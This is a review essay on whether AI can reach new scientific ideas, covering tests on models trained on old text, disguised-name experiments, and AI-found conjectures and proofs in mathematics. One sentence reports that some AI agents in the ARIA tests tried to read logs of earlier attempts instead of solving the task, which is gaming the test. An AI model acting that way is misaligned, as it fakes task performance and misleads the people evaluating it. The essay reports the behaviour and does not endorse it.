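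Newer tests of language models often have the same limitation. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes the relevant variables as already known in NewtonBench, a widely used test in which models investigate altered laws of physics. In one example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which also uses invented worlds, an AI agent had to interpret two unnamed numbers, and it took one as the strength of the source and the other as the inertia of the moving body. That is closer to what a physicist does, although the designers had still decided that there were two numbers to interpret. King considers the larger problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify to be unsolved.

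People also chose the questions in these experiments. No machine had to decide what to ask, as Kepler did when he wondered what made the planets move, or to reject a theory that already fitted the data well, as he did when he insisted on measuring from the Sun.

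## Tests of whether a language model can reach a new idea

A language model may also answer from memory in tests that don't involve planets. Panchekha points out that every model has already been trained on text about calculus, evolution and special relativity. If a model derives relativity, nobody can tell whether it worked the theory out or reproduced it from that text.

Memory can account for much of a language model's apparent skill. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which Claude and GPT models correctly answered about 85% of a small set of multiple-choice questions about genes without seeing the data the questions were about. When the gene names were disguised, the models scored 20% to 22%, no better than guessing among four answers. That score excludes one question, which they could still answer because they recognised the study from its background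 description.

### Models trained only on old text

One way to test whether a language model can reach a new idea is to use a model trained only on text from before the discovery. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. The model has 7.24 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The training text contains 54 billion tokens (words or word fragments), nearly 98% of them from Harvard Library's digitised books.

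Scanned books contain a lot of text added after printing, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses, which Luo and colleagues filtered out. A model can also pick up modern knowledge when developers teach it to answer questions, because the example answers normally come from people or a modern model. Luo and colleagues instead took their example answers from passages printed before 1913, and limited each answer to words from its passage plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

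They then looked for leaks with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They first measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-off dates, while a modern model's probabilities stayed roughly level across the centuries. They also asked each model to explain and date 1,744 of the events.

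| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | School science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

The models appear to have learned very little about events after their cut-off dates, but these leaks are hard to interpret. TypewriterLM recalled only about 36 of the 576 events from before its cut-off, so it may also have learned later facts that it can't reproduce on request. It described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to periodicals catalogued under their first year of publication. They also report that Talkie-1930 correctly named the US president in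 1936.

The scores in the last column are a bigger problem for anyone hoping to see a discovery. They come from the harder part of a school science test, where guessing would score about 25% because most questions have four possible answers. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. A model that can barely answer school science questions won't find general relativity, and its failure is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. Researchers can't easily make the models trained on old text stronger, because the supply of that text is fixed.

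### Hassabis's 1911 test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), an article by 张 (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the proposal and attempts at similar tests.

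Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest to trying it. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and 张 reports that it tended to imitate the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

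Hla's model appears to be the one that Luo and colleagues call GPT-1900, which did no better than guessing on school science questions. They also note that its developer used replies from a modern language model to train it to answer questions. Those replies could have contained a hint of later physics, so even the remark about pulses is weak evidence.

The cut-off date also matters. Einstein published the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent in a review he wrote in 1907. A model trained on everything in print by 1911 could have learned the idea from that review, and would only have to find the equations that turn it into a theory. Hla's earlier cut-off kept the idea out of the training text, but he then gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which contains it. I know of no test that has withheld the idea from a capable model and then asked for the theory.

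In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more general version, in which an AI system tries to rediscover known breakthroughs independently. The system could ask for experiments, but only those that were possible at the time.

### Hiding the names

A cheaper test uses an ordinary model and disguises the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues removed the technical terms from landmark discoveries and presented the discoveries as puzzles. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment comparing the same episodes with and without their names.

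The experiment used an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters and five episodes, three from history and two that the experimenters made up. For each episode, the model had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, so guessing would score 50%. In the relativity episode, for example, the choice was between Einstein's account and Hendrik Lorentz's, which kept the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. The model answered each question 12 times under each of three conditions, giving 60 answers per condition.

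| Episode | Real names | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant stars | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model still succeeded on relativity without the names because the formula is recognizable. The factor 1/√(1 − v²), where v is a speed as a fraction of the speed of light, looks the same whatever letters are used. Excluding relativity, the model scored 83% with names and only 35% or 42% without them.

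*Null Controls* concludes that on these five episodes the model seemed to be recalling answers instead of judging explanations. But the model also did much better with real names on the made-up episodes, whose history it can't have read. A name such as "mass" or "charge" indicates what a quantity does, as well as which famous experiment it came from. Hiding names therefore removes some physical information as well as cues to memory, as it did when Panchekha presented planets as a nanocircuit. Also, twelve repeats of one question measure how consistently the model answers it, so each condition has closer to five data points than sixty.

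Tests in invented worlds avoid the problem with historical tests but have problems of their own. When ARIA (2026) tested AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules, some agents tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of working out the rules. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests using such worlds alongside historical tests. If AI could find simple theories in both kinds of test but not in today's physics, the remaining laws of physics might be too complicated, or too hard to test, for anyone to find.

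### The argument that language models cannot "jump"

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models would fail Hassabis's test and that more training text wouldn't fix the problem. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he says that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. His example is general relativity.

He first argues that Einstein couldn't have found general relativity by looking for patterns, because Newton's theory fitted almost everything. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose long axis turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the pull of the other planets explains. Astronomers guessed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was responsible, the same kind of guess that had led to the discovery of Neptune.

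A program designed only to improve the fit could make an even simpler change, to the exponent in Newton's law of gravity. Newton's formula for orbits that turn gives the right value for Mercury's extra turning if gravity varies as the distance to the power −2.00000016 instead of −2. The American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed this in 1894. Zahavy expects a system designed to compress data to prefer this kind of patch to a new theory of space and time, because the new theory makes things more complicated before it makes them simpler.

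Deduction can't explain the discovery either, because it needs premises, and Einstein's main premise was new. He imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor rushes up and meets both at once, so they seem to fall together. Real gravity also makes all bodies fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that the two situations were physically the same. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this idea by imagining bodily sensations, which a system trained on words doesn't have. To make up for this, Zahavy proposes a simulated world where an AI system can act and see what happens.

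*Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes something similar, a language model that can call up a visual simulator partway through its reasoning, but the training data has not yet been collected.

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He also thinks AI could notice the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic fields. The remaining step is choosing the right assumption to resolve the conflict, and he doesn't test any model on it. Every physicist in 1907 had the same data, so the lack of an anomaly in it isn't a special obstacle for machines.

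### Does a new idea need a body?

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two of several replies that dispute the claim about sensation. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from quantum theory and a hypothetical particle that carries gravity. This shows that another route exists, but Feynman already knew the result. Farmer argues that some abduction is recognising that two separately developed things are the same, which may need only a good diagram or notation. Einstein's idea could be an example, since it treats a body's resistance to being pushed and its response to gravity as one quantity.

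Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck, who in 1900 was studying the light given off by hot bodies. Classical physics gives every possible vibration of the electromagnetic field the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no limit to how fast the field can vibrate, so the total energy comes out infinite. Planck supposed that energy of frequency ν comes only in units of hν, where h is a new constant. The average energy of a vibration is then

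hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

The average energy of a slow vibration is close to kT. For a fast one, with hν ten times kT, it is about 0.00045 kT, so the fast vibrations contribute almost nothing and the total energy is finite. This step does not require imagining a physical sensation.

Balani and Panda overstate the case when they say that Planck had no data to compress. In October 1900 he published a radiation formula to fit new measurements, much as Kepler fitted laws to observations. That December he introduced energy units to explain the formula, as Newton had explained Kepler's laws. The example still counts against Zahavy's claim about the body, but it doesn't show that finding patterns played no part in Planck's discovery.

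*Null Controls* gives other examples from particle physics, where theorists proposed particles because the mathematics went wrong without them. For example, the theory gives certain collisions a probability greater than one unless it includes the Higgs boson or something like it.

Balani and Panda argue that a language model with fixed parameters suffers no physical consequences for being wrong, so nothing forces it to give up a bad rule. As evidence, they cite results in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% while the measured uncertainty of their output hardly changed. These results are a good reason not to trust a model's confidence, but they don't show that discovery requires physical consequences, since a proof checker that keeps rejecting an argument can also force a system to try another.

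Luciano Floridi and colleagues raise a different objection, which Balani and Panda also describe. Human writing is full of hypotheses and explanations, so a model trained on it can produce text that looks like abduction without doing the reasoning. This objection is hard to refute from the output alone, and it would apply equally to a correct new theory. But a new theory that passes its tests is useful to science whatever process produced it.

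### How much can training data support?

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, try to estimate how often a model can say something new and true. They start from an old statistical method. If you catch 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in your net, the chance that the next one belongs to a species you haven't caught is roughly 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, μ, estimates how much the data leaves out.

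Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this to show that a model whose probabilities are well matched to its training data must make false statements at about the rate μ. They assumed that all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, which almost rules out discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume instead a frontier of plausible unseen statements, each with a chance between α and β of being true. The ratio of true to false statements the model makes on the frontier then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

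If the probabilities match well and the training set is large, the share of the model's output that is both new and true lies roughly between

α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ

where ρ is the fraction of its new statements that fall outside the frontier. Suppose μ is 20%, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is one half. Between 1% and 10% of the model's statements would be discoveries, and on the frontier it would make between one and nine false statements for every true one.

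Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on data with different shares of facts that appear only once. They then asked the models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, or changes to DNA that would produce a given level of activity. They checked the answers against results published after the models' knowledge cut-offs. In two families of models, a larger share of these facts led to more correct answers, though the link weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate.

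This is good evidence about what helps a model guess well, but the bounds limit discovery less than they may seem to, because they apply to a model's output before anyone checks it. With a reliable check, nine false statements for each true one would be acceptable, which was Patel's point about a high-temperature search. Finding a new material also answers a question whose form is already known. None of the tests required a new kind of question, or a concept like Einstein's curved space-time.

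### New ideas in mathematics

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says only briefly that mathematics might need a different kind of simulation. Gangloff (2026) argues in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that mathematicians have at least four ways of creating new ideas, so a system could be good at some and bad at others.

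One way mathematicians create concepts is to turn an existing practice into a mathematical object. Alan Turing did this in 1936 when he modelled a clerk following a rulebook as the Turing machine. Another way is to borrow from science. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to tell random processes apart. A series of fair coin tosses has an entropy of 1 bit per toss and a series of rolls of a fair die about 2.58 bits per roll, so no relabelling can turn one into the other. Mathematicians also create concepts while solving a particular problem, as Évariste Galois did when he used groups of permutations to explain which equations can be solved with roots. Finally, they connect fields that seemed unrelated.

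Gangloff thinks current systems mostly recombine and search through existing ideas. He expects them to do well at finding examples, deduction and simple transfers between fields, but not at inventing a new kind of object. Systems that propose and score candidates still need someone to specify what kind of thing to look for, whereas Turing first had to see that a clerk's routine could be an object of study. Gangloff admits that he infers this from the record of AI results and hasn't proved it.

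AI contributed to three results in 2026 that involved finding or constructing an example, which is what Gangloff expects it to be good at. In May an AI system solved a problem about unit distances between points by joining ideas from distant parts of mathematics, disproving a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, but said it still combined ideas already in the literature. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention the other two results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that breaks down in a finite time.

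The Riemann hypothesis is harder to fit into this pattern. It is a claim about infinitely many zeros, so no single example could prove it, and the proof in November shows that AI can help with more than constructions. But Riemann had already stated the goal in 1859, and Gangloff's claim is about new kinds of object. The clearest evidence against that claim would be a definition that an AI system introduced without being asked for one and that mathematicians found worth studying for its own sake.

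## Patterns and conjectures that AI has found in mathematics

Mathematicians have used AI to find new results by a method similar to Kepler's. Someone calculates many examples, a program finds a regularity in them, and a person or another program states it exactly and tries to prove it. Nobody knew these results beforehand, whereas the experiments with planetary data tested programs on known laws. People still chose most of what the programs analysed.

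### Searching for formulas

Programs were proposing conjectures well before language models existed. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that studied graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It stored example graphs, calculated quantities for each, and looked for inequalities that held in every example. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is at most the largest number of points you can pick with no two of them joined. For three points in a row, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33, and the largest number you can pick is 2, the two end points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

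The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni and colleagues published in 2021, looks for formulas for famous constants. It calculates a great many continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside fractions, and keeps any whose digits match. One of its finds is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

Stopping at the 7 gives 3.7845, and the left-hand side is 3.7844. The matching digits are evidence, as they were for Euler's sum, but a person still has to prove the equation.

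In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs and the system keeps the ones that score best. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) credits it with a better arrangement for the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The 67 problems in one large study of AlphaEvolve mostly asked for better bounds or numerical counterexamples, which suit this kind of search. Such systems come close to Patel's picture of Kepler, with many attempts and a reliable check, but a person has to decide beforehand what form the answer will take.

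### Knots and the numbers that describe them

In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with mathematicians, published a method for finding which quantities belong in a formula. A mathematician who suspects that one set of numbers determines another trains a neural network to predict the second from the first. If the network does much better than chance, there is probably a link. The next step, called attribution, is to measure how much the prediction changes when each input changes slightly. The inputs that affect the prediction most suggest what to put in the conjecture.

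Davies and colleagues illustrated this with Euler's formula for solids. Suppose the network predicts a solid's number of faces from its number of corners, number of edges, volume and surface area. Attribution should show that volume and surface area don't matter, so you can look for a rule that involves only corners and edges. The rule is faces = edges − corners + 2.

They applied the method to mathematical knots. A knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however you bend the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, comes from algebra. To compute it, you span the knot with a two-sided surface, record how loops on the surface wind round one another in a symmetric table of numbers, and subtract the number of negative eigenvalues from the number of positive ones. A table's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or reverses certain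 directions. For the trefoil, the simplest knot, the table has rows −2, 1 and 1, −2. Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2.

Other invariants come from geometry. The space around many knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. Each such knot has only one geometry of this kind, so the volume and lengths measured in it are properties of the knot.

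The mathematicians suspected a link between the two kinds of invariant. The network could predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants, and attribution picked out three numbers that describe the shape of a thin tube around the knot. The mathematicians combined these into a quantity they called the natural slope. If you start at a loop that goes the short way round the tube, and walk straight along the tube at right angles to the loop until you get back to it, the slope is how many times you have wound round the tube, compared with a curve that follows the knot without linking it.

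They conjectured that the slope is close to twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume of the space around the knot. Tests on several large sets of knots agreed, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that broke the rule. They repaired it by adding a term for the injectivity radius, which is small when the space contains a very short loop, and proved that

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

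for some constant c. Here the network showed that a link existed and where to look for it. People asked the question, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The middle of this story resembles Lakatos's account of Euler's formula, in which a counterexample leads to a better theorem.

### Combinatorial invariance

The project's second problem was about permutations, the ways of ordering the numbers from 1 to n. An arrow goes from one ordering to another if swapping two numbers in the first gives the second and puts more pairs out of order. All the orderings on the routes along arrows from one ordering to another form an interval. Its length is how many more pairs are out of order in the last ordering than in the first, so the interval from 1234 to 3412 has length 4.

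Each interval also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which mathematicians use to study how complicated symmetries are built from simpler ones. For the interval between 1234 and 3412, the polynomial is 1 + q. Mathematicians calculate these polynomials from the orderings by a complicated step-by-step rule. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the pattern of which ordering lies above which is enough to determine the polynomial, even without the labels that identify the orderings. This is called the combinatorial invariance conjecture.

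The DeepMind team trained a network to predict the polynomials from the unlabelled diagrams. It did well, and attribution showed that it relied unusually heavily on arrows for swaps involving the first or last number. While trying to understand this, Blundell, Buesing and colleagues found a new formula that splits the diagram into two simpler parts. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2022) proves the formula, but the proof needs the labels to choose the split. The researchers conjectured that any split of the right kind gives the same answer, in which case the labels wouldn't be needed. They checked this for every interval of permutations of up to seven numbers and for more than a million intervals with eight or nine.

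Blundell and colleagues' conjecture would imply combinatorial invariance for permutations, and mathematicians worked on it for several years. One group proved it for all intervals that start at the ordering 1234…n. Others made progress in different ways. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, Gaetz, Grant Barkley and Thomas Lam proved in 2026 that the unlabelled diagram determines the polynomial's coefficient of q. For permutations, the full conjecture was known to hold for intervals of length up to 12.

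In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of manuscripts by an internal model. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among them a proof of combinatorial invariance, a conjecture that had been open for about forty years. The 2021 network gave mathematicians a new formula and a new approach to the problem, but people had made the conjecture and a different kind of AI system proved it.

A stronger conjecture, still unsettled, divides an interval's routes into smaller families and predicts a number for each family from its structure alone. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) studies this conjecture and proves a first case of a still stronger version. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working in parallel, suggested the statement and proof of one of the paper's theorems, along with a formula that the three mathematicians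 then had to prove.

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer compared the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many rational points it has, with the number of solutions its equation has modulo each prime p. The Frobenius trace aₚ is p minus the number of solutions. Modulo 11, the curve y² + y = x³ − x has 16 solutions, so its trace is 11 − 16 = −5.

Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, and so lower traces. The traces for primes below 100 add up to −14 for y² + y = x³ − x, which has rank 1, and to 31 for y² + y = x³ + x² + x, which has rank 0.

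He, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Murmurations* how they came across a pattern that this rule of thumb does not predict. They took curves from a public database that specialists had studied for years and turned each one into a list of its traces. They trained a logistic regression classifier, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning, on these lists. It gives each prime a weight, adds up the weighted traces and chooses a rank from the total. With 20,000 curves of each rank, it separated rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 96%, and rank 1 from rank 2 with a precision of 99.9%.

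Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's conjecture already implied that a weighted sum of traces should indicate the rank, but this accuracy made He and colleagues want to know how the lists differed. The obvious first step was to find the average list for each group of curves. They grouped the curves by conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, and by whether the rank was even or odd. The table gives some of the averages for conductors from 200 to 400, a set that contains 256 families of even rank and 190 of odd rank. (A family here is a set of curves with identical traces.)

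| Prime | Average trace, even rank | Average trace, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 31 | −0.27 | −1.05 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 67 | −1.65 | 0.32 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

At the prime 13, the odd-rank curves have more solutions on average than the even-rank ones, as the rule of thumb predicts. At 53 the even-rank curves have more, and by 97 the odd-rank curves have more again. Plotted against the primes, the two averages form waves that cross repeatedly, which reminded the discoverers of flocks of starlings.

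The waves also keep their shape as the conductor grows. He and colleagues plotted the averages for conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 20,000 to 40,000, and stretched each plot to the same width. The peaks and crossings fell in the same places, although no elliptic curve appears in more than one plot. A peak at primes near 1,000 in the first plot would appear at primes near 2,000 in the second.

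The waves also appeared with a second method, principal component analysis, which does not use the ranks. It finds the weighted sum of the traces that varies most from curve to curve. When He and colleagues ran it on lists of 564 traces and plotted the weights in order, the weights formed the same wave. More elaborate neural networks also detected the waves, but their signals mostly reflected sums that number theorists already used to estimate rank.

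Specialists had usually followed one curve across many primes, whereas He and colleagues averaged many curves at one prime. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have seen the waves in their own data in the 1950s. The calculation needs only addition, so the classifier's contribution was to give people a reason to do it. People chose the traces as the data, sorted the curves by conductor and recognised that the result was new.

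Alex Cowan studied the waves using explicit formulas like Riemann's for the primes, in which each zero contributes a wave. An elliptic curve's function L(s) also has zeros, and the curve's conductor measures how densely they lie. This fits the finding that plots for different conductors line up after rescaling. Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for similar waves in a large collection of modular forms, which are functions with their own traces. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms don't come from elliptic curves, so her theorem does not settle the original case. Yang-Hui He still described the murmuration conjectures as open in November 2025.

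He and colleagues also suggest that this kind of classifier would probably have led someone to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture if it had never been made, because the weights it learns are close to those in the conjecture. This is plausible, but it is easier to say now that the conjecture is known. Someone would still have had to choose the traces as inputs and rank as the thing to predict, and making those choices was much of the original work.

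### PatternMiner

People ran every stage of the knot and elliptic-curve projects except the training of the network. Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, handed most of those stages to a language model. A user gives their system a broad goal, such as finding out when a certain kind of number is zero, and a budget. The model then works as an agent through a repeating cycle:

1. It chooses something that a small model could learn to predict, and calculates examples with mathematical software.
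2. It trains the small model, tests it on new examples and looks inside it for the quantities that drive its predictions.
3. It turns what it finds into a conjecture and compares this with published results.
4. It searches for counterexamples, and uses any it finds to change the conjecture or to train the next model.

The agent can try to prove a conjecture at any point, and the system puts each proof through a hostile review.

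Zeng and colleagues tried this on five problems from the combinatorialist Richard Stanley's 2000 survey of positivity problems. Most of the five involve numbers that are known from theory never to be negative, and the task is to find a collection of objects that the numbers count. The six permutations of three objects give a small example. They fall into three types, and their character table has a column for each type and a row for each basic way the permutations can act as symmetries.

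| | Leave all in place | Swap two | Rotate all three | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Some entries are negative, but the row sums never are, however many objects you permute. Stanley's Problem 12 is to find what the row sums count. Problem 10 is about multiplying rows. Multiplying row C by itself, entry by entry, gives 4, 0, 1, which is A + B + C. The number of times each row appears in such a product is a Kronecker coefficient, and here all three are 1.

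| Stanley's problem | Sessions | New results | Refuted or unproved conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: Kronecker coefficients | 17 | None | A triangle rule, refuted |
| 11: Schubert structure constants | 61 | A limit on a family of tests; an inequality that settles two published conjectures | – |
| 12: Row sums | 33 | A formula and a fast algorithm for one family | A pairing rule, refuted |
| 16: Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | 62 | Restrictions on any failure of combinatorial invariance at length 13 | Two bounds, unproved |
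| 18: Monomial immanants | 32 | Positivity for a wider family of shapes | – |

That makes 205 sessions, though Zeng and colleagues reconstructed the count for Problem 11 afterwards. The agent did not fully solve any of the five problems. It also rediscovered several known theorems.

The refuted conjectures show how the cycle works. Each row of a character table corresponds to a way of writing the number of objects as a sum. In the example above, A is 3, B is 1 + 1 + 1 and C is 2 + 1. Removing the largest part of each leaves totals of 0, 2 and 1. By a known rule, a row can appear in the product of two rows only if none of the three totals is greater than the sum of the other two. So C can't appear in the product of A with itself, because 1 is greater than 0 + 0. The agent trained a model to predict which Kronecker coefficients are zero, saw that the model relied on the largest parts, and arrived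 at this rule. It then conjectured a similar rule that used the two largest parts, but a counterexample refuted it.

To show that the row sums aren't negative, the agent tried a standard method, matching each negative term with a different positive one. A small model learned a matching rule from examples, but the rule failed on new cases because it matched two negative terms with the same positive term.

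The result on Problem 16 was soon superseded. The agent had shown that any failure of combinatorial invariance at length 13 would have to meet several strict conditions. OpenAI's proof, released after Zeng and colleagues submitted their work, shows that no such failure exists.

### Where a person had to step in

The strongest result came from Problem 11. A flag is a point on a line in a plane, and so on up through the dimensions. A Schubert structure constant counts the flags that meet certain conditions. The count is 1 if a line must pass through two given points, and 0 if a point must lie on three lines drawn at random, because the third line misses the point where the first two cross. One way to detect a zero is to ignore some of the dimensions, since if no point meets the conditions on points, for example, no flag can meet all the conditions.

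The agent looked for zeros that this shortcut misses. It found some that you can detect only if you keep five dimensions, then six, then seven. It kept collecting larger cases until Zeng and colleagues told it to look for a construction that works for every size. It then proved that for every n of at least 5 there is a zero that involves n − 3 dimensions and that you can't detect if you leave out any one of them. So no version of the shortcut that keeps a fixed number of dimensions can find every zero.

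At that point, the people supplied no mathematics and only asked for a general statement. But the agent had a list of cases with an obvious trend and had not identified that trend as the result. This matters for Patel's idea of leaving millions of AI systems to search by themselves, because a search like this one could have used its whole budget on larger and larger examples.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether looking inside the small models helps. They gave two agents the same predictions from a trained transformer and an hour each to write a rule for a task related to Problem 11. One agent also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers replaced the output of one component with its output on a different example. The rule written from predictions alone got both examples right in 174 of 249 pairs of new examples, compared with 214 for the other agent's rule. Each condition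 had only one agent, so some of the gap could be ordinary variation between attempts.

In another test, an interpretability tool did no better than random combinations of a model's internal numbers. The best feature the tool extracted separated zeros from other numbers with a score of 0.9854, where 1 is perfect, and the random combinations scored 0.9855. According to a count that Claude Opus 5.5 made from the project's records, a feature of a small model led to a conjecture 11 times, while the agent changed the question 17 times. Much of the progress therefore came from deciding what to ask next.

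### When people guess and machines prove

Patel's comparison casts the machine as Kepler and a person as Newton. In 2026 the roles were often reversed. Nicolás Libedinsky, who works on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, proposed a geometric relative of combinatorial invariance. He attached a many-dimensional solid to each of a large class of polynomials and conjectured that two solids of identical shape and size always have the same polynomial. In one matching pair, each solid is five-dimensional and has 68 corners. The usual formula for their shared polynomial sums over 1,920 symmetries for one solid and 51,840 for the other.

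*Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* (Libedinsky, 2026) recounts that Claude Fable 5 calculated 212,441 of these solids, which had 113,620 different shapes. Only the 18,630 shapes that occurred more than once tested the conjecture, and all of them agreed with it. Claude then wrote a three-page proof, given little more than the statement of the conjecture. Libedinsky corrected errors in the proof and expanded it to more than twenty pages, adding a classification of when two solids match.

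The probabilist Michel Talagrand published a number of conjectures that he considered daring. *AI's solution of Conjecture 9.1* (Park and Talagrand, 2026) explains GPT-6 Astra's proof of one of them. Talagrand and Jinyoung Park call the proof very beautiful and take no credit for it.

AI has also taken Kepler's step and Newton's in quick succession, finding a formula and then proving it, although people had chosen the problem and calculated the first cases. By February 2026 a group of physicists had worked out by hand the strength of a certain interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, for up to six particles, and the expressions were very long. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 proposed a general formula, a second OpenAI model proved it and the physicists verified it.

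### Are good conjectures now scarce?

Zeng and colleagues argue that the "proof abundance" Tao describes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) leaves a "conjecture scarcity", which makes it more important to find good conjectures in large numbers. Gangloff makes the related criticism that Tao's account follows a piece of mathematics from proof through checking and publication into the textbooks but leaves out where the claim being proved comes from.

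Conjectures are plentiful, but far fewer are ones that other mathematicians want settled. Graffiti could produce conjectures in the 1980s, and PatternMiner's agent changed its question whenever a line of inquiry ran out. Combinatorial invariance, by contrast, occupied specialists for four decades and led them to new formulas and new questions. A proof system that settles it leaves mathematicians with one fewer such problem and doesn't necessarily give them a new one.

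It is hard to say how well machines can come up with new conjectures, because mathematicians have no agreed test for a good one. The First Proof project tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) consider finding interesting conjectures at least as important as proving them, but they tested only proofs because they had no concrete proposal for measuring that skill.

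Existing tests each measure something narrower. Later versions of Graffiti kept a new inequality only if it gave a sharper estimate than all the earlier ones for at least one stored graph. This removes repetition, but a sharp inequality can still be dull. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have some AI agents develop a conjecture together with an argument for it, while others judge whether it is valid and worth studying. They report that the conjectures are hard for current automated provers. Difficulty is easy to measure but a poor guide to value, since anyone can write down a complicated statement that nobody knows how to prove or wants to prove. Using AI agents to judge value also assumes they already have the taste the test is meant to detect.

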